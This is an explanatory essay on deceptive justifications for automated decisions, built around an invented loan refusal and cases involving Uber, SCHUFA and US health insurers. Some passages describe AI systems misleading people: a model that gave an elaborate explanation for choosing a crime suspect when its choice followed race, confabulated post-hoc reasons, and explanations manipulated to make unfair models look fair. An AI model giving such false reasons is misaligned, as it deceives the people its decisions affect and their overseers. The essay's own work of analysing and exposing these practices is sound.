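# False justifications for automated decisions: how limited transparency permits them and how disclosure and audits can expose them

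## What a deceptive justification is and what limited transparency hides

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. They often give the person affected a reason for the decision. A deceptive justification is a reason that leaves its audience with a false belief about why the decision was reached, or about who or what made it. Such justifications matter most when the audience cannot check them, as is usually the case for someone who has just been refused.

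In an invented case, a bus driver named Dorota Wilk asks her bank for a loan of €9,000. The bank's software starts every applicant at 500 points and adds or subtracts points based on their file. It adds 40 points for her income, 50 for six years with the same employer and 45 for a clean repayment record, and subtracts 60 for her postcode. Her total is 575, below the pass mark of 600, so the bank refuses the loan. Its letter gives insufficient income as the only reason.

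The decision is the bank's refusal to give Wilk a loan. The operative reason, meaning a factor that made a difference, is her postcode. Without the postcode deduction, she would have had 635 points and received the loan. The justification, meaning the reason the bank offers in defence of the decision, is her income. Her income made no difference, because even the highest income band, worth 60 points, would have brought her to only 595, and the bank would still have refused her.

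Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, express this separation by writing a decision as a triple (x, f, y), where x is a case, f is a rule and y is the outcome f(x). Wilk, the decision subject, knows most of x and all of y. The bank, as provider (the organisation that runs the system and answers for it), knows f. In its letter, the bank makes a claim about f to Wilk, who has never seen the rule.

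### Intent and effect

Philosophers mostly define deception by intent. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. People can do this without lying, by making true statements that imply something false or by keeping silent.

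Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived him, while many others hold that she has only misled him. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on the study of models' inner workings, treats the second view as standard.

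Researchers often define AI deception without reference to intent, because it is unclear whether a model has any. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) defines it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Wilk's letter closely fits the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), under which an algorithm is deceptive if its operation causes someone to accept a false proposition while the algorithm itself does not operate as though the proposition were true. If the bank's software also writes the letters, it leads Wilk to accept that her income caused the rejection, even though its own points table does not work that way.

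It makes sense to ask whether an organisation intends to deceive, because its people know things and have motives. If the credit department knows about the postcode deduction and picks "insufficient income" because that causes less trouble, the bank deceives Wilk on any of these definitions. The case is harder if the bank bought its letter-writing software and never checked the reasons it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an amended definition, due to the philosopher Thomas Carson, on which it is enough that the speaker does not believe the claim to be true. On this definition, a man who has no idea what state a bridge is in deceives a woman if he convinces her that it is safe when it is dangerous. A bank that sends out unchecked reasons is in much the same position. This seems right, because otherwise a bank could avoid a charge of deception simply by not checking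 its reasons.

Showing that a model's output misleads is easier than showing why the model produced it, and a misleading output doesn't prove that the model produced it because it misleads. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second coin to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program will trade and deny it, but the denial results from the coin flip and not from its misleading effect. Shkolnikov therefore finds Park and colleagues' definition good for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular output. Someone holding a refusal letter needs the risk classified, while an engineer who has to repair the system needs the explanation.

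Suppose the bank tested its letter-writing software carefully, but the software still gives Wilk a wrong reason. On the intent-based view, the bank has misled her without deceiving her. The error also falls outside Park and colleagues' definition, because a single error is not systematic. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, propose three signs that false output is more than error: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what its audience believes and does. They wrote about AI systems, but the same test can be applied to providers. Honest errors should occur in all sorts of files, so if the wrong reasons cluster in files where the true reason would have embarrassed the bank, it is hard to believe that the errors are honest.

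Wilk holds the same false belief in each of these situations, and she will act on it. She may look for better-paid work, apply again and get the same answer. For her purposes, it makes sense to define a deceptive justification by its effect alone, which includes honest mistakes. Deciding whether the bank deserves blame is a separate matter that requires evidence about what its staff knew.

### Four false messages

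A justification can carry several kinds of false message. Four matter most for automated decisions, and the bank could have put any of them in Wilk's letter:

- **A wrong reason.** The bank names her income, which made no difference.
- **An incomplete reason.** The bank names the length of her employment. This is true as far as it goes, since ten years with one employer would have earned her 80 points instead of 50, and the loan. The postcode goes unmentioned.
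- **A false claim of fairness.** The bank adds that its scoring treats all neighbourhoods alike.
- **A false claim that a person decided.** The bank writes that its lending team has reviewed the application, when nobody opened the file.

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) distinguish five ways of misreporting a factor in a decision: an explanation can omit it, overstate it, understate it, invert its direction or invent it. They also describe why a provider might do this. A truthful explanation can reveal how a valuable model works. An insurer may find health data useful for predicting costs where the law forbids using them, which gives it a motive to use the data and leave them out of the explanation. In one of their examples, a bank employee herself decides to refuse a loan to someone she dislikes but blames the AI model's recommendation, with a made-up explanation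 to support it.

Incomplete reasons are the hardest of these to judge, because no usable explanation lists everything. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, shows that omission does damage when several grounds would each suffice for a refusal. Suppose the bank also had a fixed rule against lending to anyone with two loans outstanding, and Wilk had two. Told only that her employment was too short, she waits four years, reaches 605 points and is refused again. Such cases also make an operative reason harder to define. Removing either ground alone would not have changed the decision, so under a strict test of "would the decision have changed without it?" neither ground is operative. The sensible reading is that both grounds count and that the bank should have named both.

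Some writers doubt that a justification has to give the reasons that actually produced a decision, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, prioritizes justification over explanation. Even on that view, a bank tells Wilk something false if it presents a good reason as the one that produced its decision when it wasn't.

### How models decide and how others explain them

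Wilk's bank uses a scorecard, a very simple model, and anyone with the points table could recompute her result. Other lenders use machine-learned models. A developer supplies records of past loans, and a training procedure adjusts a large number of internal values until the model's predictions fit those records. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, note that this often produces complicated and unintuitive relationships between inputs and outputs. Such a model has no points table to consult. It still turns a file into a number, which the lender compares with a threshold, but the same postcode may count heavily against one applicant and not at all against another, depending on the rest of the file.

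A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The program around it picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, weighted by the scores, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a bank asks such a model whether to lend to Wilk, this process produces the word "refuse". If the bank then asks why, the model generates its explanation the same way, from a text that now includes the word "refuse" and the bank's new question.

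Shkolnikov uses a guessing game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the model is in exactly the same state after this reply in every run. The user then asks for the number, and the program switches to random sampling for the answer. The model may give 7 in one run and 3 in the next, so it had not chosen a number before it was asked. Similarly, a reason that a model writes after its decision may be a confabulation, meaning that the model composed it only after deciding. Such a reason may be true, but it is weak evidence of what caused the decision. Park and colleagues mention a model that gave an elaborate explanation for its choice of a crime suspect, while measurements showed that the choice had followed race.

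An explanation of this sort is post-hoc, meaning that somebody computes or writes it after the decision, separately from the process that made it. A common technique for scoring models is to build a simple substitute, such as a short list of rules, that gives nearly the same outputs as the original. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes substitutes for a whole model from substitutes that imitate it only for cases similar to a particular one. Either kind can match the model's outputs for different reasons. For example, if people in certain postcodes tend to have low incomes, a rule about income will reproduce many of the refusals that the postcode caused.

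Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word "fairwashing" for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and showed that explanations can make an unfair model look fair. Later research, surveyed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), found that post-hoc explanation methods can be deliberately manipulated.

A faithful explanation, unlike a deceptive justification, names the reasons that produced the decision and omits none that mattered. Providers can try to measure faithfulness, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A provider's assurance that its explanations passed a faithfulness test therefore means little unless we know which test it used.

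A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, without describing the model. At least two are true for Wilk. She would have got the loan with an address in another district, or with four more years at her employer. The bank chooses which one to send. If it sends the second, Wilk receives accurate and even useful advice but never learns that her postcode affected the decision.

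An outsider can often learn a good deal about a model without seeing it. An auditor with black-box access can submit cases and see the decisions, but can't see the model, the code or the training data. Such an auditor could submit Wilk's file twice, changing only the postcode, and see the refusal change to an approval. Wilk has less than black-box access, because she can see only the one decision in her own case.

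### Where the opacity comes from

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same scorecard can be opaque to Wilk and clear to her bank. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises a widely used list by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which gives three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the audience's lack of technical skill, and the gap between how machine-learning algorithms work and how people reason. For someone judging a justification, the last two amount to much the same thing, technical complexity. Two more sources belong on the list: lack of access to other people's cases, and vague wording.

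Secrecy most protects justifications that give the wrong reason, such as the bank's letter, which one look at the points table would expose. Secrecy also hides false claims of human review, since only the bank's own logs show whether anyone opened the file. Providers usually defend secrecy by saying that the model is a trade secret or that applicants would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both concerns can be real, but point out that the provider bears the harms of disclosure, such as liability and lost reputation, while the public gets most of the benefit. Providers will therefore tend to overstate the dangers, and secrecy can hide lapses, bias or lack of effort. This argument from incentives gives a reason to check providers' claims, but it does not show that any particular provider has something to hide.

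Technical complexity makes it hard to tell whether an incomplete reason is deceptive. When hundreds of variables interact, any short letter explaining a bank's decision leaves most of them out, and the reader can't distinguish omissions that suit the bank from those made for brevity. The bank itself may not know what it has left out. But complexity is a weaker excuse than providers suggest. Cofone and Strandburg observe that the provider chose the opaque model, that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well, and that even the owner of an inscrutable model can disclose its objectives and training data. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance in 2022 and 2023 interpreted this duty to mean that lenders could not claim a model was too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic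 AI* (2026) records that the Bureau withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, but that the duty remains in the statute.

A false claim of fairness can survive even when the stated reason for a decision is correct, because unfairness shows up in a pattern of decisions and each decision subject sees only their own. Cofone and Strandburg note that the results of such systems are spread across many people and that often only the provider can evaluate them. Their example is Amazon's CV-screening tool, which put women at a disadvantage. Amazon found the problem by testing the tool, but a woman who knew only of her own rejection could not have found it.

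One decision reveals little about the rule behind it. The smallest example in Abramowitz and Mattei has two possible cases and two possible outcomes, which makes four possible rules. Seeing the outcome of one case eliminates two of the rules, and the remaining two treat the other case in opposite ways. With ten kinds of applicant there are 1,024 possible rules, and Wilk's refusal leaves 512. One of those refuses everybody, and another refuses only people from her district. The bank's assurance that it treats all neighbourhoods alike concerns the other nine kinds of applicant, whose outcomes she does not know.

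A justification can be vague even when the model is simple and nothing about it is secret. Someone could refute a stated reason such as "insufficient income," but "After careful consideration, your application did not meet our criteria" gives a critic nothing to test. It also suggests to Wilk that a person made the decision, and when that is false, the vague wording makes it hard to challenge.

Vague or selective explanations can also be persuasive. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose a route on a map, showed them an AI agent's recommended route, which was typically longer, and asked them to choose again. One agent gave a long, entirely truthful description of topography and traffic signals that added nothing about the choice. Another compared its route only with worse ones. These two agents each changed people's choices more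 than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an agent that recited formulas and 18% for one that used flattery. Of the 50 participants, 44 switched at least once.

An agent that made an equally bad recommendation with no explanation, and only ranked the routes by speed, still changed 10.7% of choices. So a recommendation alone can change some choices, but most of the effect seems to have come from the wording. Participants had little to lose by picking a bad route on a screen, and switching routes does not prove that any of them formed a false belief. Wilk has more at stake and may read more carefully. But the participants could see every route's travel time on the map, and she has nothing similar to check her letter against.

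## Choosing the standard a reason must meet

If Dorota Wilk took her letter to an ombudsman, the ombudsman would have to decide whether the bank's reason was acceptable. The ombudsman could ask whether low income led to the refusal, and also whether it is a sound basis for refusing someone in Wilk's position. The answers can differ, and philosophers disagree about which question matters.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) take the distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the transfusion service will test him for it. His wish to be tested explains the donation, but it doesn't justify putting other patients at risk when his own doctor could have run the test. A scorecard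 has no motives, so its closest equivalent to a motivating reason is an operative reason, such as Wilk's postcode. A good reason is a fact about the case that makes the decision right by the standard that ought to govern it. For a loan, that standard is mostly whether the applicant can and will repay.

### The case for good reasons

Babic and colleagues argue that the right that matters to decision subjects is a right to a justification, not to an explanation. They compare the person judging an automated decision to an American appeal judge, who checks whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound without trying to find out what motivated them. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may lean towards the police, but the ruling stands if the stated reasons support it. They also think that a duty to justify decisions restrains power, because even a provider that gives a false justification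 has committed itself to something others can challenge.

Another argument is that predictive models rarely use the facts that make a decision right. They use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins that tend to go along with those facts. A bank cannot observe in advance whether Wilk will repay, so its scorecard counts her years with one employer. If the bank tells her truthfully about the postcode deduction, she learns about a proxy, but not whether people in her district default more often or whether it would be fair to count that against her if they do.

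Advocates of good reasons also claim that such reasons serve the purposes for which people usually demand transparency. Whether Wilk should have the loan depends on her finances and the bank's obligations, not on how the software reached its decision. They argue that she can use the facts to show that a refusal was wrong, and that she has nothing to contest if it was right. They treat fairness between applicants similarly. We can judge whether a human loan officer is fair without knowing her private thoughts, by asking whether her stated standards are reasonable and whether she applies them consistently. An auditor can judge software the same way by comparing the reasons given for its decisions across many files.

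Some would go further and accept any announced rule that would have produced the same decisions so far, but this seems too generous. Suppose a bank announces a minimum income of €2,000 a month, its model applies €2,100 in Wilk's district, and no applicant from the district has earned an amount in between. Every decision matches the announced rule, so on this view the bank has treated nobody unfairly. But the next applicant may earn €2,050, and the bank will refuse her under a rule it has denied having.

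Most of these arguments assume that someone reads the justification, checks it against the file and overrules the software when the file doesn't support the justification. Such a banker might notice that many successful borrowers earn no more than Wilk. If nobody at the bank opens the file, the justification plays no part in the decision, and its only reader is the applicant, who is least able to check it. Babic and colleagues recognize part of this problem, since they want people rather than software to supply the justifications and accept that a narrative is a worse justification the more it misleads.

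Public acceptance is a separate argument for short justifications, but it is a poor test of them, because people would accept a skilful false reason too. In the route-choosing experiment by Masters and colleagues, a truthful description with no bearing on the choice still changed many people's minds. People may well find a short justification easier to accept than published code and training data, because it gives them the decision, its grounds and the name of whoever is responsible. Code and data can overwhelm them with material they cannot use, or encourage them to suspect that the real code is somewhere else.

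### The case for operative reasons

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. They consider such violations a weighty objection to opaque systems. Some of the duties they describe concern evidence: whether it is accurate, whether the decision-maker ignores available evidence, and whether some of it is morally inadmissible. Others concern practical matters, such as the rule for turning evidence into a decision.

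A good reason that the bank finds after its decision cannot show that the bank met duties of this kind. Similarly, if a teacher fails an essay without reading it and later discovers that it deserved to fail, the pupil still has a complaint, even though the mark is right. Even someone who cares only about results has reason to object to this way of marking, because the same teacher will also fail good essays.

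What people can do with the information also matters. In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham connect access to information about algorithmic systems with respect for people's autonomy. Wilk needs to know what counted against her to choose sensibly between moving, waiting a few years, trying another lender and arguing with this one.

Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating donor organs that is simple, open and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned of this would trust the algorithm less, so, they argue, understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. That is true, but the example supports the other side more than they intend, because a patient who received only a respectable medical justification would have gone on trusting an algorithm that didn't deserve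 it.

A more practical objection is that the operative reason may be impossible to find. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* presents the explanations people want as difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This is a serious difficulty for large models, though not for a scorecard. Even so, a provider that cannot find the operative reason can say so, and not knowing it doesn't justify presenting some other reason as the one that decided the case.

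### Human deciders also rationalise

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to a standard that human deciders don't meet. Loan officers, for example, do not always know why they refuse people. The paper cites a researcher's remark that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one. An officer swayed by clothes may sincerely give a more respectable reason. Zerilli and colleagues argue that we accept such reasons from judges and officials, so we should accept the same kind from software, and that insisting on more could keep new techniques out of the fields that have most to gain from them.

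Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but disagree with others about the form it should take. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can describe a thing by its physics, by its design, or by beliefs and desires. We can explain why Mary stays in on Saturday night by saying that she is saving for a home, without describing her neurons. They argue that an explanation of a loan decision should likewise name the few significant factors and leave out the model's inner workings.

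This argument is persuasive about how much detail a reason needs, but it doesn't justify giving a false one. "Mary is saving for a home" is short and pitched at the right level, but it is wrong if she stayed in to avoid her sister. Zerilli and colleagues recommend the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which include saying only what you believe. The bank could have given the true reason, "mainly your postcode", which is no more technical than "insufficient income".

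People do seem to ask less of human decision-makers. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, we could correct for the mistake by asking either less of software or more of people such as loan officers.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that human and AI decisions are equally transparent. Hill still defends a higher standard for AI, because the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar across people, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals. Someone reading a loan officer's letter has some idea which prejudices to look for, but a model may disadvantage a group in a new way that a plausible reason conceals.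 Hill offers no measurements, and the argument is stronger for complex models than for Wilk's scorecard, where the hidden factor is a long-familiar one.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) disputes the claim that human and automated decisions are equally opaque. Part of the evidence for that claim comes from experiments on "choice blindness". Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly switched the pictures, and most participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. But in follow-up studies, the misled participants later chose the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on policy opinions, many people accepted false feedback about their own views, and the resulting change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

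Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience will face criticism if her later decisions don't fit that reason, so she has an incentive to make experience count in them. Even if her reason was false when she gave it, it may become true of her later decisions.

A program that explains another model's outputs has no such influence on the model. In one of Peters's examples, a system predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, and the explanation program wrongly gives age as the reason. It will keep making this mistake until a programmer notices. Feeding the explanation back into the model could make the model less accurate, and people chose it for its accuracy. Peters therefore warns that human-sounding explanations can create a false impression of transparency,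 because people assume a commitment that isn't there. A language model that writes out its reason before deciding is a partial exception, because it generates the decision from text that includes the reason.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and knew of no study that compared how accurately the two are explained. The experiments show people sticking to a choice, but not applying a stated reason to new cases, which is what Wilk's neighbours would need from a loan officer. Peters fills the gap by observing that accusations of inconsistency are rare, but they would also be rare if nobody could compare the decisions, and refused applicants usually can't. A later change of practice also doesn't help the first person who received the false reason. Still, if a regulator holds a bank to the reasons in its letters, the bank can rewrite its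 points table until they are true, which its software cannot do.

### Two versions of Wilk's refusal

Suppose first that the refusal was correct. After rent, which the scorecard doesn't record, Wilk has €150 a month left, and the repayments would have been about €210. "Insufficient income" is then a good reason to refuse her, although the operative reason is still her postcode. If the letter only has to give a good reason, it passes. That standard has some appeal here, because the bank has spared her a debt she couldn't afford and told her something true about her finances.

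If she later finds better-paid work, she will be able to afford the loan, but the postcode deduction will still keep her below the pass mark. Some of her neighbours could already repay a loan easily but are refused one because of the same deduction, and their letters don't reveal this.

Now suppose that the refusal was wrong. Wilk has €600 left each month, and the bank writes truthfully that a deduction for her postcode took her below the pass mark. This letter fully meets a standard that requires only the operative reason. Wilk still has no loan, but she knows that she can dispute whether people in her district really default more often, and whether that should outweigh her own clean record. If the bank had needed a good reason, it might have had to lend to her. It might also have written "insufficient income" again, since a fluent writer, human or machine, can defend nearly any decision,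 and Wilk would have struggled to prove that her income was sufficient.

It makes sense, then, to establish the real reason for a decision before asking whether it is a good one. European Union law supports the first step by entitling people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

### Which uses need which standard

If Wilk appeals for a fresh decision, the reviewer looks at her finances and decides again, so good reasons are enough. But she may object to how the bank decided, perhaps because it relied on a default that belongs to someone with the same name. She then needs the operative reason, or she will spend the appeal correcting the wrong thing.

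The comparison with appeal judges fits the first kind of appeal better than the second. An appeal judge has the whole trial record, while Wilk has only a letter. Babic and colleagues concede that the trial judge's real motive would be relevant if there were evidence of a bribe, but they treat this as an extreme exception. Improper motives may be less exceptional in automated decisions, because a provider has most to gain from giving a false reason when it should not have used the true one.

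Someone who wants a different result next time needs all the operative reasons, since removing one of two sufficient grounds for rejection doesn't change the result. Advocates of good reasons reply that applicants do better to meet reasonable standards than to study the quirks of an imperfect model, some of which, such as a penalty for ethnicity, they could never overcome. That advice is sound if a person with authority to overrule the model will read the next application, but not if the bank simply follows the score. The bank's own engineers need both kinds of reasons. They can't repair a rule without knowing the operative reasons, and they need good reasons to decide what to put in its place.

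Detecting discrimination depends on operative reasons, because an auditor must find out whether a factor such as ethnicity, or a proxy for it, made a difference to the decision. Stated reasons can still help an auditor who sees many of them. For example, the bank might refuse people in Wilk's district for earning less than €2,400 a month, and otherwise similar people elsewhere only for earning less than €2,000. Either limit might be defensible alone, but the difference between them shows that the district affects the decision. An auditor who checks good reasons for consistency can therefore uncover an operative one. The bank can defeat this check by citing income to one applicant and length of employment to the next, so that no two letters conflict. The auditor then has to compare the decisions themselves or obtain the points table.

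## Checking whether a person or a machine decided

Anyone looking for the actual reason Dorota Wilk was refused a loan first needs to know whether the bank's software or a loan officer made the decision. The reason is in the points table if the software decided, but if an officer did, it lies in what the officer read and thought, and the table may not matter. If the bank's letter says that its lending team reviewed her application, an outsider can often check that claim without seeing the model.

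The claim also has legal consequences, which give the bank a motive to misdescribe what happened. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person really decided. It prohibits such decisions in principle if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their own view and contest the decision.

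Decision subjects can also lose access to information when a human reviews the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch rulings about Uber, explains that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to information about a decision's logic to fully automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes.

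A provider may also want to blame a computer for a decision that a person made. Schneider and colleagues imagine a bank employee who refuses a loan herself and says that the model recommended refusing it. A provider may therefore want a regulator to believe that a person decided and an angry customer to believe that the computer did.

### Uber's driver deactivations

Uber's claims about human review have come before both a court and a regulator. In the court case, Uber had told four drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software used dozens of rules to flag suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's internal protocols, these employees were to consider facts beyond the software's output. The first court accepted that people had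 reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

On 4 April 2023, the appeal court held that software alone had deactivated three of the four drivers. It concluded that Uber had not shown the review by its employees to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how these employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before making a final decision. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) notes that Uber's own privacy statement said it made automated decisions when deactivating users for fraud.

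The court ruled the other way in the fourth driver's case. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is good evidence that somebody listened to the driver, but it doesn't show that the interviewer could overrule the software.

The ruling means only that Uber failed to prove its claim. Someone on the risk team may have opened the files. It still makes sense to expect the proof from Uber, because only Uber had the records and the drivers could hardly have shown what happened inside an office in Kraków.

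The regulator's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority first fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the European Union.

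In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling), a Reuters report, says it is the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR.

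The authority found that software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Software also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The French authority describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

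Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It also said it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says that the authority examined policies Uber had discontinued years ago, and that its safeguards include human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal.

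Much of this defence is compatible with the authority's findings. Software alone can impose a suspension, even a brief one. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and it is more relevant to the size of the fine than to who decided. The two accounts do conflict on permanent deactivations for low ratings, because Uber says people decided all of them and the authority says software decided some. Records showing who closed each account, and what that person looked at first, should settle the question.

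The European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, states that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### When a score counts as the decision

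When one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, each can say that the other decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

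In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. The score then plays a determining role, so the agency that produces it must satisfy the conditions of Article 22.

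The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not owe the applicant any information about the logic behind it. The bank would owe that information but generally wouldn't have it. SCHUFA's statement that its partners decide may be accurate about who signs the contract, but an applicant learns little from it about what determined the result.

The ruling doesn't treat every score as a decision, and it sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose that Wilk's bank bought its scores from an agency and lent to 10 of every 1,000 applicants below the agency's recommended threshold. This suggests strong reliance, though the bank might have studied every file independently and reached the same answers, since people with low scores often have other weaknesses too. The best files for telling these explanations apart are those in which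 the other evidence contradicts the score, for example because the agency has confused two people with the same name. If the bank refuses those applicants as well, it is hard to believe that its staff are making the decisions.

### Health insurers in the United States

Two American disputes concern whether an insurer's doctors really review the claims it refuses. Cigna uses a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as grounds for the treatment. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes this account, saying that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that nobody is denied care because the reviews take place after treatment.

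Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California later that year, alleging that its doctors signed refusals without reading the files. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

The other dispute is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, and dismissed the rest. The contract claim rests partly on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Both judges ruled only on whether the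 lawsuits could continue, not on whether the allegations were true.

### Evidence of genuine review

Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A job title or a line in a protocol shows at most that a review could have happened. To find out whether it did, an ombudsman or auditor can ask how long reviewers spent on each case, how often they overruled the software, what they saw, and what the logs recorded at the time.

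Time is the easiest of these to check, because the arithmetic needs no access to the model. Suppose Wilk's bank refused 9,000 applications in the month she applied and sent every applicant the sentence about its lending team. The team's two reviewers each worked 140 hours that month. The bank's manual allows ten minutes for a review, including reading the file and checking the applicant's income and repayment record.

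The team had 280 hours, enough for 1,680 reviews of ten minutes each. At least 7,320 applicants, or 81%, therefore received a letter describing a review that cannot have taken place as the manual requires. The bank would have needed eleven reviewers to give every application the required review. If the two reviewers did open every file, they had less than two minutes for each on average.

This calculation favours the bank because it assumes that the reviewers took no breaks, attended no meetings and never looked at an approved application. It can't show whether Wilk's file was among the 1,680. A larger team wouldn't prove that reviews took place either, because people can be at work without opening the files. Averages can also mislead in either direction. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on a difficult case and thirty seconds on a hopeless one may be doing the job well, so an auditor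 should ask for the time spent on each file.

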